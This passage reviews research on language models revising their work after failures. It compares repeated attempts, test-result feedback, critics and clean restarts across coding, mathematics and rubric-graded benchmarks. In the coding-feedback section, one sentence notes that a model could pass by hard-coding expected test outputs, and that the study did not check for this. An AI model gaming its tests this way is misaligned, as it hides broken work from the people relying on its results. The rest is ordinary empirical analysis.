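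Other work supports deleting failed attempts. Gumaan's *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent that must make T calls in a row without an error. The agent's error rate per call is ε₀ when the transcript is clean and a higher rate, ε₁, when it contains a failure, so its chance of success is (1 − ε₀)ᵀ in the first case and (1 − ε₁)ᵀ in the second. Gumaan fitted this model to results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, and reports that ε₁ was 7.1 times ε₀. At that ratio, with ten calls and a clean error rate of 1%, the chance of success would fall from 90% to 48%.

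In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused Qwen3-8B partway through household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and edited the transcript without changing the simulated house. Inserting one to three failed actions lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length. Deleting one existing failure raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, though on a different set of cases, and some of that gain may come from the shorter transcript.

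These findings are compatible with Gumaan's. Wang and colleagues counted completed tasks rather than repeated actions, and the failures they deleted could be earlier in the transcript, with later steps left in place. In those cases, the model continued from a different transcript than the one that had led to the error.

### The model's own mistakes

A program generated Gumaan's broken calls, and the model would not have produced any of them under greedy decoding. The first study therefore mostly measured whether seeing a mistake in a transcript leads a model to make it when it otherwise would not. This differs from user feedback, where the model itself wrote the answer the user is complaining about.

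*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested both kinds of mistake. Eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters chose moves in Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Some failed moves came from a program, as before, and others were among the model's own top three choices. The table shows how often greedy decoding produced the failed move, by the move's initial probability.

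| Initial probability of the move | Before the attempt | After the move and error message | After a description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Over 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

Recording a failed move pulls its probability towards a middling level, so an unlikely move becomes more likely and a likely one becomes less likely. If the model was going to make the mistake anyway, the full record prevents it more often than a description that leaves the move out, but the model still repeats the move more than a third of the time.

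This changes the practical conclusion of the first study, which was that the effect is most dangerous when the failed action was already plausible. The first study's free runs, in which the model made its own mistakes, agree with the later result. The model repeated its mistakes 31% of the time when the failure stayed on record and 80% of the time when it was deleted.

The effect also varied more in games. Even with the program's moves, Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to repeat a failed move. The unwanted effect was clear for illegal moves, but for legal moves that lost the game it was too small to distinguish from zero. Blocking failed moves nearly eliminated exact repetition in free play, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79%, because the models replaced one illegal move with another.

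Gumaan also tested published versions of OLMo 2 1B from several stages of its training. The effect was already present in the base model, which had learned only to continue text, not to follow instructions or respond to feedback. That supports the copying explanation. Most of the effect disappeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. This is one small model, and results may differ for models trained in other ways.

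### Larger models

Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect is smaller in larger models. The corrective gain in the office tests was −23.92 nats at 135 million parameters, −18.62 at 360 million and −13.91 at 1.7 billion, mainly because the copying term fell. SmolLM2 is the only family with more than one size in the study, and Qwen3-0.6B did worse than the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. A line fitted to all six models reaches a gain of zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, depending on the model, so Gumaan rejects the line as a forecast.

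Experiments with larger models measure accuracy, not corrective gain or the rate of exact repetition after a complaint. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers scored each step from the previous total, so an old error didn't count twice. Larger models were no more resistant, but errors in the history didn't reduce the accuracy of models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

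Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the transcript as the model's own earlier replies and asked the same question again. With five such replies, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming problems fell by an average of 36%. In smaller open models, repetition grew with the number of copies of the wrong answer. When Gemma 2 9B chose a wrong option on GPQA, it was the planted one 70% of the time after two copies and 99% after ten. Nobody in these conversations told the model it was wrong, though, which it could reasonably take as a sign that its answer was acceptable. The experiment therefore shows that models copy their earlier answers when nobody has corrected them.

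Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of large models, reported in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models a problem and a wrong solution, and told them to check the solution before writing their own. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of competition mathematics problems, 60 in all.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.0 |
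| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, lost two or three points of accuracy. The open models lost far more, and on most tests, telling them the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

The open models did more than copy text. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Cheng and colleagues found that new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts written without it were.

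The drafts came from a few of the open models, so GPT-5 and Gemini were always given another model's mistake. If large models behave like the small ones in the game study, this design overstates the harm from a model's own errors. But when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy also fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent solutions rose.

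Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by training GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after finding an error in a draft. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%. The untrained model scored 51.9% without a draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

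## Sixteen models given five attempts with different kinds of feedback

Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro mistakes that other models had made. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 commercial and open models on their own mistakes. Each model had up to five attempts at a task. In some runs it received feedback after every failure, and in others it received none. The runs without feedback are needed for comparison because a model that tries five times will sometimes succeed by luck.

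### Pass@K and Seq@K

Pass@K measures success over K independent attempts without feedback. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A model that succeeds 20% of the time fails five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so its Pass@5 is 67%.

Seq@K allows the same number of attempts, but with feedback after each failure. The chance of success can now change from one attempt to the next, so the formula becomes

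1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)

where p₂ is the chance of success on the second attempt after the first has failed, and so on. Suppose the first attempt again succeeds 20% of the time. If feedback raises the chance to 40% on each later attempt, Seq@5 is 90%. If the failed answers in the transcript instead lower it to 10%, Seq@5 is 48%, and the model would have done better with five fresh starts.

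These formulas describe a single task, but a benchmark mixes easy tasks with nearly impossible ones. On one of the benchmarks below, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 36.7% of the tasks in a single independent attempt. If every task had been equally hard, its Pass@5 would have been 90%. It was 50%, because Sonnet failed many of the tasks every time. More attempts do little for such tasks, so feedback has the most room to help on them.

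### The tasks and the feedback

Yen and colleagues used existing benchmarks:

- AdvancedIF, by He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, tests whether a model follows complicated instructions, including standing instructions that a developer sets before the conversation begins. Human experts wrote the prompts and the rubrics, and an answer must meet every item.
- CL-bench, by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, gives the model a long document with information it cannot have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country. Yen and colleagues used two parts of it, domain knowledge reasoning and rule system application. A domain reasoning task has 16.7 rubric items on average, and again the answer must meet them all. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models that Dou and colleagues tried, solved 23.7% of the whole benchmark.
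- HealthBench and ResearchRubrics contain medical questions and research tasks, also graded against rubrics.
- The coding tasks come from *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024). The model solves a simple Python problem and then uses its solution in a harder one.

Some runs gave only binary feedback. In others, the grader gave diagnostic feedback, either as a verdict on each rubric item or, in coding, as up to two failed tests with the expected and actual results. In still others, a language model acted as critic, sometimes with access to the rubric and sometimes without.

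The samples were small. Most models worked on about 30 tasks per benchmark, so a single task could change a score by more than three percentage points. The coding results are more reliable because they cover 40 tasks from HumanEval Pro and 45 from MBPP Pro, with three runs of each. Yen and colleagues started with 100 coding tasks but removed 15 because their tests called a function the prompt never named. The models also aren't the newest. Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, and Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, both have successors.

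### Using feedback as a separate skill

The four models that took the coding tests performed similarly until they received feedback. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval Pro tasks that each solved within five attempts.

| Model | No feedback (Pass@5) | Binary feedback | Failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |
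| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |

Without feedback, the best model scored 11 points higher than the worst. When the models could see failed tests, the gap was 52 points, and Gemini 3 Flash had moved from last place to second. On MBPP Pro, its score rose from 52.6% to 97.8%, and it overtook DeepSeek on that benchmark too. A model could in principle cheat by writing the expected results into its code, since the final grade depends on the same tests. The feedback included an instruction not to do this, but Yen and colleagues don't report checking whether the models followed it.

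The difference matters when choosing a model for work that involves corrections. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who tries all four models on ten HumanEval Pro tasks, picks the best, and then uses it with feedback on other tasks. The chosen model solved an average of 70.8% of the new tasks when the developer picked by Pass@5, and 96.8% when the developer picked by Seq@3. The Seq@3 trial also cost slightly less ($0.81 instead of $1.02).

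Rankings also changed on AdvancedIF, but less meaningfully. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest Pass@5 of seven models, at 50%, but tied for first place when it saw the verdict on each rubric item. With that feedback, every model solved at least 28 of the 30 tasks, so their scores differed by at most two tasks. Sonnet 4.6 was also the usual grader for this benchmark and could have favoured its own answers.

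In a more general test, Yen and colleagues compared scores without feedback (Pass@5) and with feedback (Seq@5) across 26 combinations of model and benchmark. The rank correlation between the two was 0.68, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Much of that agreement comes from the first attempt, which is the same under both procedures. For the gains from later attempts alone, the correlation fell to −0.08. A model's gain from extra independent tries thus seems to be no guide to its gain from feedback.

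That figure is limited evidence of a separate skill. Its 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.31, which is consistent with a moderate relation in either direction. In 11 of the 26 combinations, extra independent attempts added nothing. On AdvancedIF, Qwen3.6 27B rose from 66.7% to 100% with feedback and Sonnet 4.6 from 40% to 100%, so Sonnet's larger gain reflects only its lower start. The coding tests, which are not among the 26 combinations, are better evidence because the models had similar scores without feedback and saw the same kind of test results.

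### Revisions that ignore the feedback

Part of the gap in coding comes from exact repetition. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The copying that Gumaan measured in small models could explain Qwen's repetition, but so could certainty about the solution. Yen and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations.

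One of the faulty coding tasks shows the habit. The model had to write a function, `below_zero`, that detects when an account balance turns negative, and a second function that does the same for several accounts. The prompt mistakenly gave both functions the same name, but the tests called the second one `any_account_below_zero`. The feedback showed the failed call, including the correct name. Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted the same code three times. On its fourth attempt, it correctly wrote that the task contained "a copy-paste error" but kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was identical to its first. Sonnet 4.6 also guessed a wrong name at first, but changed it on its second attempt and passed.

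A program can detect identical code, but checking whether a reworded answer addresses the complaint requires reading it. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 do this check for 842 revisions from AdvancedIF, domain reasoning and the two coding benchmarks.

Of these revisions, 186 (22%) met none of the requests in the feedback, 289 (34%) met some and 367 (44%) met all. The model Opus assigned these labels. When Claude Sonnet independently labelled a sample, it agreed with Opus on 80% of the revisions, and less often on domain reasoning.

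In one AdvancedIF task, the model plays an adviser on side jobs and has instructions to decline questions on other subjects. The user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered the question and received feedback that it should have declined. In every revision, it kept arguing that AI does not make painting irrelevant. It changed the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting on commission, and failed all five attempts. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback on this task, added a refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

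Sometimes a model fails partly because of the requirement or the critic. DeepSeek V4 Pro was playing a strength coach for women when a 20-year-old who played on a men's netball team asked for a chest training plan. DeepSeek correctly refused, but the rubric required it to give the user's gender as the reason, and in all five attempts it referred to the netball team instead. Many people would have accepted the first refusal. The critic in this run also phrased its feedback as questions, an indirect way to ask for one particular sentence.

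Many of the revisions that met every request still failed because of regressions. These were most common on AdvancedIF and domain reasoning, where a single missed item fails the whole answer. In one domain reasoning task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems, under 18 requirements. Its first four attempts missed four, three, two and then one of them. The fourth attempt's only fault was overlooking a damaging generalisation about a group of people. The fifth attempt fixed this but suggested new wording for passages that the review was supposed to pass on to someone else. The previous two attempts had met that requirement, so GPT-5.2 still had one failure at the end of the run.

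### What the critic has to know

Counting solved tasks hides partial progress, so for domain reasoning Yen and colleagues also took the rubric items that a model's first answer failed and counted how many its best attempt met. The table combines results from five models on 30 tasks each.

| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
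| Binary feedback | 34.4% |
| Comments from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Comments from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

Independent attempts repaired over a third of the failures because answers vary by chance and the count uses the best one. Adding comments from a critic who didn't know the rubric made almost no further difference. The comments seem to have hurt Claude Opus 4.7, which repaired 26.0% of failures with them and 37.2% in independent attempts.

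The comparison is flawed for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 because the critic that knew the rubric gave them direct instructions, while the critic that didn't only asked questions. The critics' comments therefore differed in style as well as in knowledge of the rubric. Both critics asked the other three models questions, and the result was much the same. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, repaired 69.8% of its failures with the critic that knew the rubric and 42.0% with the one that didn't.

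Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, help explain why an uninformed critic is so little use here. They examined the rubrics of CL-bench and found that most items concern local rules about what a valid answer looks like. In their example, a user asks for a log of anomalies in a stream of events. One rule in a 40,000-token document requires the log to contain the exact words `Sequence_Gap_Warning` if an event number is missing. A model that notices that a number is missing but leaves out the warning fails. The user's question gives no hint of 76.7% of such rules, although 95.5% can be found in the document. A critic with only a general sense of quality will overlook the same rules as the model that wrote the answer.

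Zhong and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1, which solved 22.55% of the tasks in a single attempt and 22.67% with a general critique added. The score rose to 28.14% when the model first listed the requirements in the document, then wrote its answer, checked it against the list and repaired it. Listing the requirements after the first draft gave only 23.67%. Zhong and colleagues think that by then the draft has fixed the structure of the answer, and local repairs can't change it enough. In 83% of the failures that remained when the model made the list first, the missed requirement was on that list.

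A user who knows what the answer must contain can therefore give much more useful feedback than a second model asked only to find faults. The user also has to mention every fault, because models in the tests by Lee and colleagues made little progress on rubric items that the feedback left out.

### When "it failed" is enough

Binary feedback raised scores on domain reasoning by about one point, averaged over six models. In coding, it raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 26 points on HumanEval Pro and 17 on MBPP Pro, compared with independent attempts. Gemini 3 Flash gained 8 and 10 points on the same two benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash hardly changed.

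Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out for itself why its code failed. A programming task usually contains enough information for this. A model told that its function is wrong can reread the problem, try some inputs in its reasoning and look for a case it missed. In a domain reasoning task, the model is told only that at least one of about 17 requirements is unmet, and it may have no information about that requirement. But the information in the task is not enough on its own, because DeepSeek and Qwen received the same problems and the same message and did not benefit.

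### Replacing old attempts with a summary

To find out what a model loses when the harness summarises its earlier attempts, Yen and colleagues compared 2,520 pairs of runs on the same tasks. In each pair, the model saw the full attempts in one run and the summary in the other. The table shows how the summary changed the share of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
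| HealthBench | −14.4 |
| ResearchRubrics | −7.2 |
| CL-bench, domain reasoning | −6.1 |
| AdvancedIF | −0.5 |
| HumanEval Pro | +0.5 |
| MBPP Pro | +1.8 |

The losses occurred on tasks with long answers and many requirements, probably because a model without its previous answer has to rewrite it from scratch and may lose parts that were already right. Short programs are easier to rewrite.

The coding results also suggest that copying old code isn't the main thing holding these models back, since removing that code from the transcript raised their scores by one or two points at most. This evidence is only indirect, because a summary can still quote or describe the old code.

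### Reviews of 3D objects

*3DCodeEdit* (2026) tests newer models and gives them feedback that supplies a different kind of missing information. A model edits a program that builds a 3D object in the modelling software Blender, for example to turn an armchair into a rocking chair. It sees only the program and the instruction, so it has to predict what shape its code will produce. A separate model then compares pictures of the old and new objects against a checklist. The feedback experiments used 312 of the benchmark's 2,592 tasks, with up to eight rounds of revision.

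After each edit, a reviewer looked at the pictures and reported what was wrong. The reviewer was usually GPT-6-luna, a small OpenAI model. In one review from the rocking chair task, the reviewer said that the two curved rockers ran across the chair from left to right, and told the model to turn them so they ran from front to back. The model did so, and the reviewer accepted the result.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. In the "own pictures" column, the model saw images of its result and decided whether to revise. In the next column, it wrote a full review of its own result in a separate conversation. In the last two, a different reviewer listed which requirements passed and failed, and in the final column it also described the faults.

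| Model | One attempt | Own pictures | Own full review | Pass/fail list | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 64.7 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 75.6 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.6 | 74.0 | 83.3 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6 | 55.4 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 36.9 | 49.7 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.0 | 33.0 | 37.2 | 43.6 | 50.3 |

GPT-6-luna reviewed all of these models except itself, for which GPT-6.1-sol took over.

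The full review raised GPT-6.1-sol's score by 20.9 points. Letting the model reason longer before a single attempt helped less. Its score that way peaked at 74.7% at the second-highest reasoning setting and fell to 70.5% at the highest. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-luna also gained more from reviews than from longer reasoning, but Sonnet 5.5 scored higher with longer reasoning (73.7%) than with reviews (71.2%). The comparison doesn't control for computation, since a reviewed edit can involve eight rounds of writing and checking. No setting in the table gives the model several independent attempts, so the experiment has no counterpart to Pass@K.

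The reviewer in this experiment never saw the grading checklist and wrote its own from the instruction and the pictures of the original object. On domain reasoning, a critic without the grading checklist achieved nothing, but here each item on that checklist corresponds to a phrase in the instruction, so a careful reader can reconstruct nearly all of it. The reviewer also had pictures of the finished object, which showed faults that are hard to find in the code.

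### Why a weaker reviewer was enough

GPT-6-luna solved 36.9% of the tasks itself, far fewer than GPT-6.1-sol or Opus 5.5, but as a reviewer it helped those two models about as much as their own reviews did. Reviewing an edit is easier than making one, because the reviewer can look at the result and say whether the rockers point the right way, while the editor has to predict how a change in the code will alter a shape it can't see. The procedure also simplifies reviewing by having the reviewer check one requirement at a time and break each into details such as number, size and direction.

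GPT-6-luna was a less accurate judge than GPT-6.1-sol. It agreed with a person's labels on 82.4% of 210 checklist items, compared with 93.8% for GPT-6.1-sol. The strong models could probably handle some wrong reports because they could check them against the instruction and both versions of the program, and their prompt warned that the critic could be mistaken.

The separate review also made the models check their work more closely. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.3 revisions per task when it saw pictures of its edit and could declare itself satisfied. When it reviewed the same kind of pictures in a separate conversation, requirement by requirement, it averaged 1.5 revisions, and its score rose from 76.0% to 83.0%.

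Weaker models did need reviews from another model. Qwen3.8-27B reached 37.2% with its own reviews and 50.3% with GPT-6-luna's. Some models made little use of even good reviews. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which can't process images, averaged seven rounds of revision per task with GPT-6-luna as its reviewer, but its score rose only from 8.7% to 13.5%.

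## When further rounds stop helping, and when to start again

When further rounds help as little as they did for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a user can continue, stop, or clear the conversation and start again. The choice depends largely on whether another round would give the model new information.

### Twelve turns of "improve it"

In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested rounds that contain no information about what is wrong. They gave four models 50 tasks in each of three fields: scientific ideas based on a keyword, Python data science code from the DS-1000 benchmark, and very hard competition mathematics. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.

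After the first answer, the model received the same instruction 11 times. Three of the instructions were vague ("improve it", "make it better", "refine it"). Others named a goal: more novel or more practical ideas, faster or more readable code, and in mathematics either more detail on each step or a different method. Javaji and colleagues give two versions of the vague wording, one saying that the model's work "can be better" and one that it "is good", so it is unclear which version the models received.

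Ideas changed most in the first few turns, and the instruction determined the direction. When the goal was practicality, Claude reached near-perfect scores for clarity and feasibility by turn 8. When the goal was novelty, it went too far. Its first idea for the keyword "ocean currents" was a swarm of tiny sensors that follow currents and map them. By turn 3 it was proposing quantum-entangled organisms that form an ocean-sized mind, and by turn 12 it was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. A Gemini model scored each version out of 10. By turn 3, originality had risen from 6 to 9 and feasibility had fallen from 5 to 1, and neither score changed after that.

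In code, the first answers were the best. Claude passed the tests on up to 90% of the tasks at turn 1, but its pass rate and GPT-OSS-20B's often fell to nearly zero by turn 4. With the vague instruction "make it better", Claude's code grew to 2.5 times its original number of lines at turn 2, 26 times at turn 4 and 44 times at turn 12. With the same instruction, GPT-3.5 and Llama, which started with lower pass rates, ended at four to five times the original length. Asking Claude for readable code instead limited the growth to about 10 times.

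Code could also get worse while still passing its tests. In one task, Llama had to label every second tick on the axes of a set of charts. Its first solution passed, and the Gemini judge gave it 7 out of 10 for suiting the size of the problem and 8 for readability. Llama then spent 11 turns on tiny speed improvements. Nine of those versions passed and two crashed, and by the end the scores had fallen to 1 and 2.

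In mathematics, more turns seemed to help. Llama's accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5% over the 12 turns and Claude's from 32.4% to 45.2%, with most new correct solutions appearing between turns 8 and 12. Llama's final accuracy depended heavily on the instruction. It reached about 82% when told to elaborate on each step, compared with 44% for "make it better", 34% for "improve it" and 22% or less for the other two instructions. The 40.5% is close to the average across all five.

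Llama's 82% is hard to believe. It is higher than Claude's 76% with the same instruction, on problems that Llama almost never solved at first. By turn 12, only 1% of the phrases in Llama's elaborated solutions were new, so its text had almost stopped changing during the turns that supposedly brought the most successes. Unit tests checked the code, but a Gemini model judged the mathematics. It was given all 12 attempts together, alongside the correct answer, and may have accepted long, repetitive solutions too readily. The late gains remain doubtful until someone checks the final answers mechanically.

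Claude also changed correct answers to wrong ones in later turns. On a problem whose answer was 14, it answered 15 for two turns, 14 for the next four, and 15 again for the last six. Nothing in the transcript indicated that 14 was correct, so Claude had no reason to keep it.

### How much the missing task explains

From turn 2 onwards, the models in this study saw only their previous output and the instruction, whereas an ordinary chat also keeps the original task in the transcript. Javaji and colleagues chose this design as a stress test. They ran no version with the task in view, so they can't say how much of the collapse in code was caused by removing the task.

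The missing problem statement probably caused most of the collapse in accuracy on DS-1000. An answer there is a fragment that has to fit into a fixed program, use the variables defined in it and leave its result under the expected name. Without these requirements in its context, a model may rename a variable or wrap everything in a function, and the tests then fail even if the code works on its own. A mathematical solution usually restates its problem, which may be why accuracy didn't collapse on the mathematical problems.

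Losses were much smaller in experiments where the model could still see the task. When GPT-4 revised its answers unaided, its accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points on both Shinn and colleagues' Rust problems and Huang and colleagues' school mathematics problems. These experiments used different tasks and fewer rounds, but a fall from 90% to almost nothing is far larger. The missing task may also explain some of the growth, since a model that isn't told what a program is for can easily interpret "better" as more general or more elaborate.

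DeVilling (2025) describes a smaller experiment with much the same design in the forum post *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed and improved their previous output for ten rounds, in 144 sequences. The average difference between one draft and the next, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, fell by 55% between the early and late rounds. Correctness did not rise, and wrong answers often remained, in tidier prose. DeVilling calls this pattern the Mirror Loop. In some sequences the model received one outside check at round three, such as a calculation or the result of running its code. The drafts then changed 28% more, and some of that increase lasted for the rest of the sequence. The post gives no figures for whether the check made the final answers more accurate, so the extra changes may not have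 been improvements.

### Whether debugging ability decays

Test results give the model something new in every round, but even then the gains shrink. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, let 18 models attempt the HumanEval exercises up to six times, with error feedback after each failure. They described the results with an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, E(t) is the share of the remaining problems solved after t rounds of debugging, and λ is the rate of decay. The number of rounds until this share has fallen by θ percent is

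t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the decay rate λ was 1.33, so its effectiveness fell by 80% in 1.2 rounds, which the method rounds up to two. For Codestral 22B, λ was 0.34, and the same loss took five rounds. Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models lose 60 to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, so there was no decay curve to fit.

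The conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. E₀ measures how well a model writes a program from scratch, so part of the "loss" is the difference between writing a program and repairing one. The remaining problems are also harder than the ones already solved. Suppose a model faces 100 problems. On 60 of them it has a fixed 90% chance of success at each attempt, and on the other 40 a fixed 10% chance.

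| Attempt | Easy problems left | Hard problems left | Solved | Share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 58 | 58% |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 9 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 32.4 | 3.8 | 11% |

The success rate falls by 80% in three attempts, although the model is exactly as good at each problem as at the start.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compares several ways of using eight iterations in small code models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One is blind resampling, where the model writes a new program each time without seeing its earlier failures. About half of the possible gain came within two iterations, and returns were close to zero by the seventh, whichever method the models used. Blind resampling leaves no failed attempts in the transcript that could make later ones worse, so the most likely reason for its decline is that the problems still unsolved were the harder ones.

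### Ten rounds on hard problems

Gains lasted longer in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, June 2026). Zhang and Kothari tested four models on 450 programming problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job interview questions. They then picked the 32 problems that the models failed most often and gave the models up to ten rounds on each. The transcript included the task, all earlier programs and all feedback. After a wrong answer, the feedback showed the failed test with the expected and actual output.

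DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 problems in a single attempt, but with its best settings it solved 22 within ten rounds. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, kept improving over many rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often levelled off after one or two. Further attempts stopped helping after eight rounds in a preliminary run of DeepSeek-R1, but that run covered only ten problems, so eight rounds isn't a general limit.

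The type of error mattered as well. Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next program passed more tests. By that standard, the models fixed 15 of 17 compile errors in Java and about a third of wrong answers, but only about a fifth of the programs that ran too slowly. A compile error message includes the line and the fault, while the message for a slow program was only an instruction to optimise the algorithm.

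On one problem, o4-mini passed 98.3% of the tests, then 99.1%, then all of them. On another, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs that were all too slow, and nine of them passed exactly 99.56% of the tests. Both models started close to a solution, but only o4-mini's failures changed from round to round. For a user deciding whether to continue, a change in the failures is a more useful sign than the number of rounds.

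The two studies don't contradict each other. Models solve most HumanEval exercises early, leaving only the hard ones, whereas Zhang and Kothari started with hard problems. Adnan and Kuhn warn that their decay rates depend on the set of problems. The LeetCode study didn't test ten independent attempts, and its 32 problems were those on which the models had done worst, so some of the successes could have come from trying again, even without feedback.

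### Fresh starts on short programs

Adnan and Kuhn also tested restarts. When their formula predicted that effectiveness had fallen by 50 or 80%, they cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. The total stayed at six attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | First attempt | Six attempts, no restart | Restart at 50% | Restart at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
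| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 72.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Mistral | 29.9 | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 51.2 | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 68.9 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 83.5 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Codestral 22B | 58.5 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Devstral 24B | 84.1 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 76.2 | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

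Restarting raised the score by about four points on average. The two small losses, for Codestral and Devstral, were one problem each. The average gain is better evidence against long transcripts than the decay curve is, because the problems and number of attempts were the same with and without a restart. It doesn't show that the formula finds the right moment to restart, since Adnan and Kuhn didn't compare it with restarts at arbitrary times.

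*Try Again, Don't Look Back* helps explain the benefit. When models saw their failed program with placebo feedback, which had no information about the error, their pass rates were lower than with blind resampling, by 6.1 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6.9 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. Replacing the placebo with real feedback made no significant difference. These small models lost more from seeing their failed code than they gained from the error message, as expected from the copying that Gumaan measured. At 7 billion parameters, blind resampling was no longer clearly better than the best alternative.

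Larger models, by contrast, can use test results well enough that continuing with feedback works better than starting over without it. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared five attempts with error feedback to five independent samples on HumanEval. Independent samples worked slightly better for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 4 Scout did better with feedback (89.6% against 86.0%), and Llama 3.3 70B gained 2.4 points from it while using less than half as many tokens. The two methods used different temperatures, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. The gap was far wider for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in tests by Yen and colleagues, where seeing failed tests nearly tripled its HumanEval Pro score compared with independent attempts.

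### A theorem in favour of clean restarts

The most general argument for clearing the transcript is the Context-Contaminated Restart Model, which Zhanfu Yang of Rutgers University sets out in *Why Retrying Fails*. If p₀ is the chance of success with a clean transcript and p₁ the chance after a failure, an agent that keeps its failures succeeds within K attempts with probability

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

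An agent that clears the transcript before each attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ of succeeding at least once in K attempts. This is higher than the probability for an agent that keeps the transcript if p₁, the chance of success with earlier failures in the transcript, is lower than p₀. The model assumes that p₁ is lower, and this has to be tested empirically.

The evidence is one pair of results from the coding agent Verdent, which solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, each with a 76.1% chance of success (p₀), three should solve 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to contamination and calculates that the chance of success on each later attempt (p₁) must be 11.3%. The close fit is weak evidence for this explanation, because Yang chose the one unknown, p₁, to match the one result, 81.2%.

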